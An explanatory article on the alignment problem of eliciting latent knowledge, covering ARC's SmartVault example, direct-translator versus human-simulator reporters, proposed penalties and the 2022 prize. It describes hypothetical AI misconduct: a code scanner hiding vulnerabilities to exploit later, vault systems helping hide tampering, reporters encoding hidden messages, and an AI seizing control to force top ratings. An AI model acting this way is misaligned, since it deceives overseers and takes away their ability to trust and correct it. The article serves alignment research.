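# Eliciting what a model knows: one fact during training, or any fact at deployment

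## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and when would the answers be used?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report truthfully what it knows, even where no human can check the answer. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They credit earlier researchers with a closely related problem, ontology identification, which is the task of matching the concepts in a machine's picture of the world to those in a human's.

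Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily state in its output. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives a small example. A language model that is asked what happens when you break a mirror may answer that you get seven years of bad luck. If asked whether that is true, the same model would probably call it a superstition. It had the correct information when it gave the first answer, but its training rewarded it for continuing text the way people usually do. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, 2026) gives a more worrying example, in which a company uses a model to scan code for security holes. The model has aims its developers never intended, and it does not report some of the holes so that it can exploit them later.

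Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that the 2021 report did not specify from whom "latent" knowledge is hidden. They define a fact as latent if the person asking the question cannot observe it. The model may observe the fact directly, or it may only be better at inferring it. Their example of the second case is a drone that streams its camera picture and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot interpret the laser measurements, so the drone may have a much better idea of the size and distance of the objects in front of it.

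### Some background from machine learning

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers choose a loss, which measures how badly the network does on an example. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over a great many examples. Nobody decides how the trained network does its task. Between input and output, the network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which must contain whatever it has inferred about the input. Developers can read every activation, but they mostly do not know what the activations represent.

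For many tasks, no one can write down the correct output in advance. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program instead scores the model's attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training responds only to this score, called the reward. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "reward hacking" for models that converge on unintended solutions with a high reward, and notes that developers have begun to encounter it when training models on software tasks.

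Generalisation is what a network does on inputs outside its training data. Many functions fit any given set of training examples, and the data don't determine which of them the network learns. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical robot that earns a reward whenever it puts a strawberry in a metal bucket. If strawberries were the only red things around during training and the bucket was the brightest object, the robot may have learned to throw red things at bright things, and nothing in training would reveal the difference. Outside training, it might pull off somebody's red nose and throw it at a streetlight.

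### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate their problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a vast array of sensors and actuators, which can stop even a very sophisticated robbery if used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so the owner trains an AI system to do it.

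The system's central model, called the predictor, takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate forecast videos, giving high ratings when the diamond sits safely on its pedestal and low ratings otherwise, and another model learns to predict those ratings. The vault then searches over many possible action sequences, runs the predictor on each, and carries out the one whose forecast video has the highest predicted rating.

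Some action sequences, such as shutting the door, are simple enough for a person to follow. Many are not, but people can still rate their results from the forecast video. Suppose one sequence stops the thief, while another lets the thief leave with the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. The two forecast videos look the same, so they get the same rating, and the search does not favor the first sequence. This can happen without any part of the system wanting to deceive anyone. Astral Codex Ten describes a vault that learns directly from rewards instead of searching with a predictor, and that vault fails in the same way. A thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the overseer sees a diamond and gives a reward, and gradient descent moves the system towards helping thieves with their photographs.

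Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras and have them watch each other, but they do not want to depend on this. It may stop working once plans become complicated enough. The owner would also have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the machine that is supposed to guard it.

They would rather use the information the predictor already has. It correctly predicted that the camera would show a diamond after a long and strange series of actions. If those actions included tampering, the predictor could hardly have been right without accounting for the tampering somewhere in its computation. People also understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room.

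So the designers give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. The reporter answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" It has to learn this from examples, and people can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand. The obvious plan is to put a weak AI, whose tampering would be clumsy enough for anybody to notice, in charge of the actuators and have people label what happened. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger system makes plans that nobody can follow.

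### Two reporters with the same training score

That hope can fail, because at least two different reporters would do perfectly on such examples. The direct translator answers from the predictor's picture of the world. The human simulator gives the answer a human would believe after seeing the same video and actions.

To make the difference exact, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and humans both reason with Bayes nets, but with different variables. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which. The human net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable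 accordingly. The human simulator takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, identifies the core of the problem as the difficulty of learning the direct translator's kind of mapping, from an AI's model of the world to a human's.

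Let z be the predictor's internal state for some plan a, v the video it forecasts from z, and Q the question. The direct translator computes an answer T(z, Q). The human simulator computes H(a, v, Q), the conclusion a human would draw from the plan and the video. The training labels come from humans who look at actions and video, so they are also values of H.

Four cases are enough to show the consequences for the question "Is the diamond in the room?" They assume that tampering always replaces the camera's picture with a convincing image of the diamond on its pedestal.

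| Diamond | Camera | What the video shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Intact | Diamond | Yes (correct) | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Intact | Empty pedestal | No (correct) | No | No |
| Present | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (correct, by luck) | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Tampered with | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

In the first three rows the human label is correct and the reporters agree. They part company only in the last row, where the diamond is gone and the camera hides it, and this is also the only row where the owner badly needs the answer. (The choice of question matters a little. Had the owner asked whether the camera shows the real room, the third row would separate the reporters as well.)

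If developers keep cases like the last row out of the training data, both reporters get a loss of zero, and the data don't favor either one. If such a case slips in with the label a human would give it, the direct translator is penalized for being right, while the human simulator copies the mistake and gets no penalty. Christiano and colleagues then tried richer training data and a series of penalties meant to rule out the human simulator, and they found a counterexample to every one.

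Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets as a simplification, arguing that a method which fails in so simple a case cannot be relied on in a messier one. To show that the two reporters can be defined without loose talk of diamonds, they also build a version in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks probabilities over the histories of individual cells, while the humans see only the total number of living cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. The humans infer "objects", such as one that moves diagonally, from how these totals change. Each reporter needs only a few lines of code to calculate how likely such an object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator adds up the probability of all the cell histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator reduces each cell history to its totals, infers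 objects from the totals as a human would, and reports the resulting probability.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the same contrast for language models, between faithfully reporting what the model internally represents and reporting what a judge would infer from limited evidence.

### When does a model "know" that its answer is wrong?

A reporter should not be called dishonest for getting wrong something the predictor never worked out, so Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if it meets three conditions. First, the model must understand the question, which it does if it can predict how humans would answer nearly any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Second, the answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete. Sw​apping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a clear enough case, but replacing its atoms one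 at a time over many years is not. Third, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign of this is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

An appendix spells out the third requirement in a longer list. The fact must have observable effects that humans roughly understand. It must matter for the model's original task, so that the best output would have been different if the fact had been different. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably correlate with the fact, and that correlation must improve the model's performance on its task. The model's output on the particular input must also score better in the real world than it would in a world where the false answer was true. One of the report's robbery examples fits these conditions well. The thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and long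 afterwards the screen rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip does well only because its computation contains something that corresponds to the screen. If the attached reporter still answers that the diamond is there, it is hard to attribute that answer to ignorance.

These tests are for spotting clear failures, and the report does not define knowledge. Christiano and colleagues say that humans must still make the final judgement, and that they do not expect a formal definition before someone solves the problem. The lack of a definition mattered little in 2021, because every method they knew of failed in ways that nobody would dispute. It would matter more for a method that failed only in debatable cases, though they would consider such a method real progress.

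The rest of their problem statement is more exact. It starts from an ordinary model M, trained to minimise some loss L with no attention to honesty, which they call the unaligned benchmark. Whoever wants to solve ELK must supply a modified model M⁺ that can also answer questions, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The result must meet three conditions:

1. M⁺ runs in about the same time as M.
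2. When nobody asks it a question, M⁺ gets about the same loss L as M.
3. Given a question Q, M⁺ produces an answer A that it does not unambiguously know to be worse than some other answer A′.

The first two conditions are needed because somebody would eventually deploy the other model if the honest one were much slower or much worse at its job. The third condition is the hard one to meet, even though it allows M⁺ to be wrong about anything it has not worked out. ARC also requires solutions to work in the worst case, so the conditions must hold however training shapes the model's internals.

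Friedl and colleagues have since tried to make the informal part precise. In their version, an agent's beliefs are a causal model of the world, a question is about the value of one variable in that world, and an honest agent reports what it believes that value to be. A solution is a training strategy that produces an agent which can answer such questions, is honest, and is "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally however conditions shift. In their example, a robustly capable weather reporter learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind", so it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. This formal version makes it possible to prove results about the problem, but it assumes optimal behaviour under every shift, which real networks can at best approximate.

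### How many questions, and when?

Discussions of ELK can easily confuse two choices: how many questions the model must answer truthfully, and what happens with the answer. The rest of the comparison depends on keeping these choices separate, which is the only purpose of the four-way division below. ARC does not use this division.

The scope of the problem depends on how many questions the model must answer. ARC's target is what it calls narrow elicitation, which despite the name covers any question that already means something to humans and has an unambiguous answer. Single-fact elicitation is a far smaller target, in which the model is repeatedly asked one fixed question about different episodes. The SmartVault needs little more than this. Christiano and colleagues write that asking whether the video shows what is really happening in the room would be enough for evaluators to avoid plans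 that involve tampering. They also consider training a reporter for one precise question, and remark in a note that even a single trustworthy answer might help, for instance by forcing a more general reporter to agree with it.

The second choice is when to use the answers. In training-time elicitation, developers ask about an episode that occurs while the model is still learning, and use the answer to decide whether to reinforce the behaviour, discard the episode or repair it. In deployment-time elicitation, they ask about a live action or output of a finished model to decide whether to trust it or block it. A wrong answer during training can affect the model's parameters, because the process reinforces whatever passed the check. At deployment, a wrong answer lets one action through without changing the model, though that action may do serious harm, such as emptying the vault.

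| | The answer grades an episode in training | The answer judges a live action |
|---|---|---|
| **One fixed question** | "Did this solution cheat?", asked of each programming attempt before the reward | "Does the video show what is really in the room?", asked of each plan before the vault acts |
| **Any clear question** | Whatever people need to ask about predicted futures in order to score them, with the scores then serving as a reward | Whatever an operator wants to know about what a finished system is doing |

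Some examples don't fit neatly into one box. Finke's code scanner belongs in the right-hand column, and in a sense we have only one question to ask it, which is what it has found. But the answer is a list of security holes, not a yes or no. The SmartVault partly belongs in the left-hand column too, because the human ratings train the model that guides the search as well as ruling out particular plans.

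ARC's report covers both columns. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI called Cakey, which is trained by baking cakes and getting a score from 1 to 10 for how delicious they are. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. The researchers hope to prevent this by having people, with help from AI, ask plain questions about the futures that different plans would lead to, and score those futures on the answers. The scores go into a reward model, which is used to train a better-behaved baker, so here the answers are used in training. They add in a note to the same passage that the reward signal could equally well guide a search over actions, as in the vault, in which case it would be used when the AI acts. The report also has an example for the bottom right-hand box, in which AI systems are building a complicated factory in Tanzania and the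 people responsible want to know whether it makes drones designed to kill them.

Later papers consider both training and deployment. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that methods that look inside a model can find knowledge the model has but does not express, and calls on AI companies to disclose how they detect deception during both training and deployment. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) concerns safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. If a model's outputs need not reflect its beliefs, a guarantee that the outputs are honest gives no assurance about what the model knows or intends. The paper concedes that its design does not fully solve ELK, but maintains that its safety guarantees do not require a full solution.

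The word "training" can mislead here, because in all four boxes the reporter must be trained before anyone can use its answers, whether to assign rewards or to stop a robbery. Reading the activations directly does not obviously avoid this. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) restates ELK as the search for patterns in a network's activations that robustly track the true state of the world. A researcher who finds a promising pattern must still decide whether it tracks the diamond or what people would believe about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues make much the same point about interpretability research, the effort to understand networks from the inside. If a single neuron stood for the diamond, an interpreter could simply look at it, but when the concept is a very complicated function of the activations, the interpreter can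 invent the structure that people hoped to find.

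## Why is no training method known to give honest answers in every case?

When the Alignment Research Center invited the public to work on ELK at the start of 2022, its researchers had no method that works in the worst case. They wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for each strategy they had thought of, they could describe a case in which the trained model gives plainly bad answers to straightforward questions despite knowing better. They added that such cases might never come up in practice, but gave them great weight because of how the researchers test ideas.

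### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" replies with a test case, a hypothetical world with just enough detail to show how the predictor and the humans reason in it. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder can then dispute the scenario, either by asking for details until a contradiction appears or by arguing that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs another test case. Otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

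The SmartVault plan was a first round of this game. The builder proposed training the reporter on easy questions. The breaker responded with two mismatched Bayes nets and the human simulator, a reporter that gives whatever answer a human would believe.

The rules favour the breaker, because a test case need only be possible. A strategy must work even if the network is one tidy Bayes net, though nobody expects a real network to be like that. The researchers do exclude some cases, such as reporters that answer correctly in every year except 2022, when they say "banana", because they expect ordinary training techniques to rule these out. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy and makes people doubt that elicitation should be possible at all.

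This standard may well rule out methods that would have worked. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They say that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to believe either that elicitation will turn out to be easy even for very intelligent systems, or that weaker systems that people can still supervise will help solve the problem before it becomes serious. In *My research methodology*, Christiano concedes that the worst case is a much higher bar and may be impossible to meet.

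Their main reply is that a method relying on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could stop working soon after the systems reach human level, perhaps with no clear warning and too little time to develop another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study. Researchers can try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and they can use very simple examples, because a worst-case method has to work on those too. This second argument is less convincing. Finding one story in which a method fails is quick, but being confident that no such story exists may require understanding how trained networks behave, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary.

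The researchers would still use an imperfect method in an emergency. If they had a powerful AI and little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as suspect if even one of them reported tampering. They think this could plausibly work in simple cases but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to run their own learning or planning processes internally.

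### Better labels

The human simulator does well in the SmartVault because the labels come from people who watch the video. So the builder next proposes getting labels from somebody who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes down what really happened.

The operator has an advantage even over equally intelligent observers. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anybody exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer and loses points for it.

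But the reporter could simulate a more thorough human. The operator used only ideas that people can have, so a reporter with enough computing power can check for all hundred flaws in human terms and find number 9. It will miss the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and in that case the direct translator would also be wrong. The two reporters' answers will therefore differ only when the vault's AI exploits something no human would think of, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory that depends on physics people don't understand.

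People could learn that physics, perhaps with help from AI assistants that run experiments and check arguments. Proposals for training such assistants safely include debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Very roughly, they break a task into smaller and smaller pieces until a person can check each one. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that all of this works and that the assistants honestly report what they find. The operator can then label the data using the best understanding that humans and assistants have reached together.

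The breaker answers that the humans and their assistants may need far more computation than the predictor did to gain the same knowledge. The predictor learned through gradient descent, but they have to learn through hypotheses, experiments and explanations that people can follow. The researchers give the example of AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a particular protein folds the way it does.

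ARC allows a solution to use only slightly more computation than ordinary training. That may not be enough for assisted humans to learn everything the predictor has learned. In that case, a reporter could simulate the best-informed human possible within that limit, answer every training question correctly, and miss any tampering that relies on something that human doesn't know. A builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, using a similar amount of computation, but Christiano and colleagues don't see how to show that.

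If gradient descent is good at finding models of the world, people might adopt the models it finds, as a speculative proposal called imitative generalisation suggests. The method searches over possible changes to the human picture of the world and estimates what a person who accepted each change would predict. It keeps the change that leads to the best predictions, after penalising changes that people find improbable. The operator then runs the vault and uses the improved picture to label the results.

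### Ontology mismatch

The operator can do this only if the improved picture still contains diamonds. It might add facts about transistors and leave familiar objects alone, but the picture that predicts best could also have no concept of "diamond" or "robber". Or it could keep the words but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. The humans would then have an excellent forecasting model but no way to use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room. This mismatch between the predictor's concepts and human ones is called ontology mismatch.

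Christiano and colleagues describe several ways an AI's concepts could differ from people's. An AI might model the world in terms of atoms, while people think in terms of solid objects and fluids. It might forecast society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worry most about messier cases, in which a network's computations don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. They point out that parts of existing language models already look like this, though these models may use mostly human concepts that nobody has located yet.

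A mismatch doesn't rule out translation. The researchers imagine that aliens run our universe as a simulation and give us its code, along with the program that turns it into pictures. Discovering the code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But once we had it and could watch ourselves walking around in the pictures, we might match its parts to everyday things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we found it. If people can recognise the right match, they could perhaps describe how they do it and train a reporter to meet the same standard. But nobody has managed to describe such a test for an arbitrary model, and if developers search for any reporter that gives good answers in training, they may get the human simulator again.

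Christiano and colleagues were very unsure whether finding the right match, the older problem of ontology identification, made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. They thought much of the rest came from predictors that learn or plan internally.

### Penalties on the reporter

The Alignment Research Center suspects that better data alone cannot solve ELK, and that training must also take account of what happens inside the model. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the reporter's loss. Let A(R) be the loss of reporter R on the training questions, P(R) the penalty, and λ a number that sets how much the penalty counts. Training then tries to minimise

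A(R) + λP(R).

If the labels contain no errors, A is zero for both the direct translator and the human simulator, so training should favour whichever has the smaller penalty P. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

The builder penalises complexity, because a direct translator sounds simpler than a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans think, including how their concepts relate to each other, while the translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor.

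This fails if the predictor is large enough. The human model stays the same size however big the predictor is, while the rules for translation can keep growing. Working out how many people are in a room is fairly easy from a model of rigid bodies, harder from a model of molecules, and harder still from one of atoms or fields. The researchers' version in Conway's Game of Life shows the same effect. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only needs a description of how the object behaves, which grows more slowly, so it is simpler for large enough objects. The same can happen with a reporter that answers only one question.

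Penalising computation time should favour the direct translator, because the human simulator must work out what a human would infer from the whole video to answer even one question, while the direct translator may be able to look the answer up. A huge predictor is a problem here too, because if it has 10¹³ variables, reading the relevant ones could be slow. But the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, and this may save more time as the predictor grows.

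So the breaker also has to assume that the human simulator's task stays fairly easy. Some inference problems are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but they don't help the builder because they could defeat both reporters. The builder needs training questions that are hard to answer by simulating a human but easy to answer from the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, because they cannot rule out that somebody will find such questions.

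**Dependence on late variables.** The predictor computes its forecast video last. The human simulator needs that video, but the direct translator can read the diamond's position from earlier activations. The builder lets the reporter read any of the predictor's activations, but penalizes it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them, plus the reporter's own computation. In the earlier example of the fake screen that rips long after the theft, the direct translator can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will contain a clue.

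Sometimes, however, it is possible to tell what humans will believe before it is possible to tell what is true. Suppose a very competent robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can ever detect it. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether it will be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "Yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that humans will believe it is. If this shortcut ever saves computation on the training examples, training can favour it, and the reporter will then miss this kind of theft.

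A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless in a predictor with a different internal layout. The human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that stores the video in the same way. The builder therefore adds a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with.

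A human simulator can avoid this penalty by making itself work with only one predictor. Before answering, it checks a few details of the predictor against a stored description and outputs gibberish if they don't match. The check is quick to run, but a long description would make the reporter more complex. The breaker gets around this by choosing a predictor that is enormous but has a short description, such as a simulation of trillions of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Christiano and colleagues consider this enough to defeat the approach but say the question isn't completely settled, because a good predictor must also describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that description may be long.

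**Inconsistency across inputs.** A human simulator's answers can each look reasonable but form an odd pattern together. Suppose that in a certain set of cases the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber, and the actions include a harmless-looking step that makes camera tampering 49% likely. People can see this step but think tampering is only 1% likely. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people would give it 2%.

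When the human simulator sees a safe-looking diamond, it reasons as a person would: either the vault stopped the robber or somebody tampered with the camera, and the two are equally likely. One explanation is enough, so it rarely reports both. Over many such cases, the reporters give these answers:

| | Tampering | Robber really stopped | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% |
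| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | less than 1% |

The direct translator gives the two events probabilities of 49% and 1%, and gives both together about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. If the human simulator's two events were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The simulator's figure is lower because it works backwards from the video, so the builder can penalise the shortfall.

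The breaker then imagines a human simulator that adjusts its answers to pass the test. It starts with the human answers, searches for suspicious correlations, and changes some answers to remove them. This requires information about the direction of human errors, and getting it from the full predictor could take a lot of computation. But a smaller model might be enough. If the human model has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N could reveal many human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation.

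Christiano and colleagues call this last argument very far from watertight. They think it quite possible that some consistency check makes faking much harder than honesty. They would also be happy with a partial success, in which the best-scoring reporter uses direct translation as one of several tricks, because somebody might then be able to extract the direct translator and discard the rest.

### Errors in the labels

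So far the builder has had perfect labels. Real labels contain mistakes, and the ones that matter are systematic, meaning people would repeat them whenever they saw the same kind of video. As with the mislabelled tampering case in the SmartVault, each such mistake penalizes the direct translator but not the human simulator.

The penalty formula shows how many mistakes are too many. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels contain systematic errors and that disagreeing with a label costs c. The direct translator T then has an average loss of εc on the questions, and the human simulator H has none. Training prefers T only if

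λ(P(H) − P(T)) > εc.

The left-hand side is the advantage that the penalty gives to honesty, and if it is zero, even a tiny ε favours the human simulator. This is why the researchers worked on the penalty first. A penalty that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect will still favour it when the labels contain some errors, but until somebody finds such a penalty, it's hard to know how clean the labels need to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about essentially the same problem earlier, put more weight on bad labels and expected them to make this kind of training fail once AI became powerful enough.

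Christiano and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- Penalise an answer only if a person is confident that it is clearly worse than some alternative. An honest answer then costs nothing merely for differing from the one a person would have chosen. (Probabilities need extra care, because a 10% forecast is not clearly wrong just because the event happens.)
- Train a second AI to point out how a human label might be wrong, and leave the question out if the person becomes unsure. This should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will say.
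- Make training need less data. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 may leave no errors at all. The methods that reduce the need for data must not themselves favour the human simulator, however, and the researchers suspect that a direct translator may need a lot of data in the hardest cases.
- Look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers confusing questions, then relabel them or throw them out.

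They think error rates as low as one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. But training can produce the human simulator even when every label is correct, so none of the remedies removes the need for a penalty that favours the direct translator.

### The 2022 prize

ARC then opened the game to the public. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy that survived all its published counterexamples. An entry could win without solving ELK if the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. In the first round, the researchers evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

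The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which was for an idea that was new to ARC and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to show where it failed. The researchers were pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches they had already considered.

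The largest group of winning proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. A direct translator's answers contain information about the predictor's state, while a human simulator's answers only repeat what the video implies. But a dishonest reporter can hide extra information in its choice of words. Entrants proposed to strip out the wording and check the answers for consistency. The breaker replied that a reporter could still hide its message in facts that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The observations can also leave open whether anybody tampered with the camera, so the reporter might choose its answer to that question, the most important one, to encode its message.

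Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the robber puts up a fake screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The world has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To penalise such jumps, developers have to measure how much the world has changed, and the simplest way is to compare the predictor's activations. That fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting "not" into a sentence changes the activations only slightly even though it describes a very different world.

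Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to run "what if" experiments. Developers make the smallest change to the predictor's state that causes the reporter to answer one question differently. They then let the predictor continue from there and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter can check one particular spot in the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds them, it reads the change as a coded description of the "what if" and answers as a human would if told to imagine it. The developers' method will select a change to that spot because only a very small change is needed there.

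Other proposals relied on the hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest. Developers train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and reward each reporter for differing little from the one before. Direct translation may be the easiest way to answer for a simple predictor, and updating the translator slightly for each new predictor could then be easier than switching to simulating a human. The breaker supposes that at some point the predictor starts forecasting in a completely new way. To stay honest, the reporter must learn to translate the new method from scratch, and simulating a human may be a smaller addition. The reporter could then be honest about whatever the predictor stores in the old way and dishonest about the rest.

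Other proposals would compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could still answer questions but not work out what a human would believe. The Alignment Research Center admits that its counterexample to these proposals may require too much computation, and that compression does seem to make a bad reporter's task harder.

Most of these counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating a human takes much less complexity or computation than translating from the predictor. If that is true, the human simulator can include extra tricks to get around each new rule and still be simpler or need less computation than the translator. If it is false for the networks that companies train, many of the rejected strategies might work. The game can't show whether the assumption holds for those networks, because the breaker only has to show that a network where it holds is possible.

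### The 50% estimate

In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors had different views. The researchers were optimistic partly because several penalties already seemed to deal with the simplest version of the human simulator. They were no longer sure that they faced one fundamental obstacle rather than a series of technical ones.

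Work since the prize has not produced a solution. The Alignment Research Center later released a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it called an open problem central to its approach to ELK. Presuming independence means estimating how a complicated system behaves by treating its parts as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

This work has since grown into a different research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it, giving one researcher's own view. ARC now hopes to estimate from a network's internal workings how often it would behave catastrophically, and then train it to lower that estimate. This replaces the plan to train a reporter. The method must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. So far, ARC has estimators that beat random sampling for some simple networks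 with random parameters. The researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the structure that training adds to a network. A related idea, checking whether an output looks good for the right reasons, is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

None of this shows that Christiano's 50% estimate was wrong, because it was about whether a solution exists, not how soon someone would find it. Friedl and colleagues claim impossibility in the title of their 2026 paper, but their result applies to a formal version of the problem in which agents must act optimally however conditions shift. The shorter-term forecast has fared worse. Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand clearly what makes it difficult. The contest produced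 new strategies and new ways to break them, but it didn't settle whether there is a fundamental obstacle.

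## Which restricted versions of the problem are easier?

No strategy in ARC's 2021 report solved narrow elicitation, though the word "narrow" can make it sound like a small and manageable part of ELK. Even the question about the diamond in the SmartVault falls under it. Researchers have had to restrict the problem further to make it easier. They can fix a single question, add more sensors and a set of examples they trust, or assume that they already have a slow model that gives safe answers.

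### What narrow elicitation covers

Narrow elicitation, as Christiano and colleagues define it, doesn't require the model to decide whether a human word applies in borderline cases or to explain concepts that people lack. There may even be important events taking place that nobody knows how to ask about.

The model does have to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from all the others. Suppose a camera shows people who seem to be living happy lives. The ordinary explanation is that the people are there and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In each case, the scene looks normal only because somebody deliberately made it look that way. The model doesn't have to describe the trick. It could even answer that the scene came about by chance, as long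 as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks it at 7:06 whether this is the chair they sat on at 7:05. Normally the AI should say yes, because people use the idea of "the same chair" to explain why it looks the same at both times. If somebody has replaced it with a carefully chosen lookalike, it is plainly wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair. If somebody replaced it one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it is still the same chair. The model doesn't have to settle that argument, but it would still be wrong to say that nothing had happened. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes a similar argument about a diamond that a robber replaces with an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally keeps its structure because small disturbances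 can't change it, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the structure as it was.

In other cases, people's concepts are poor. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should agree that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned everybody on the guest list, the AI should say there was no miasma. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a method that got this case wrong, because the concept is too vague to support unambiguous statements.

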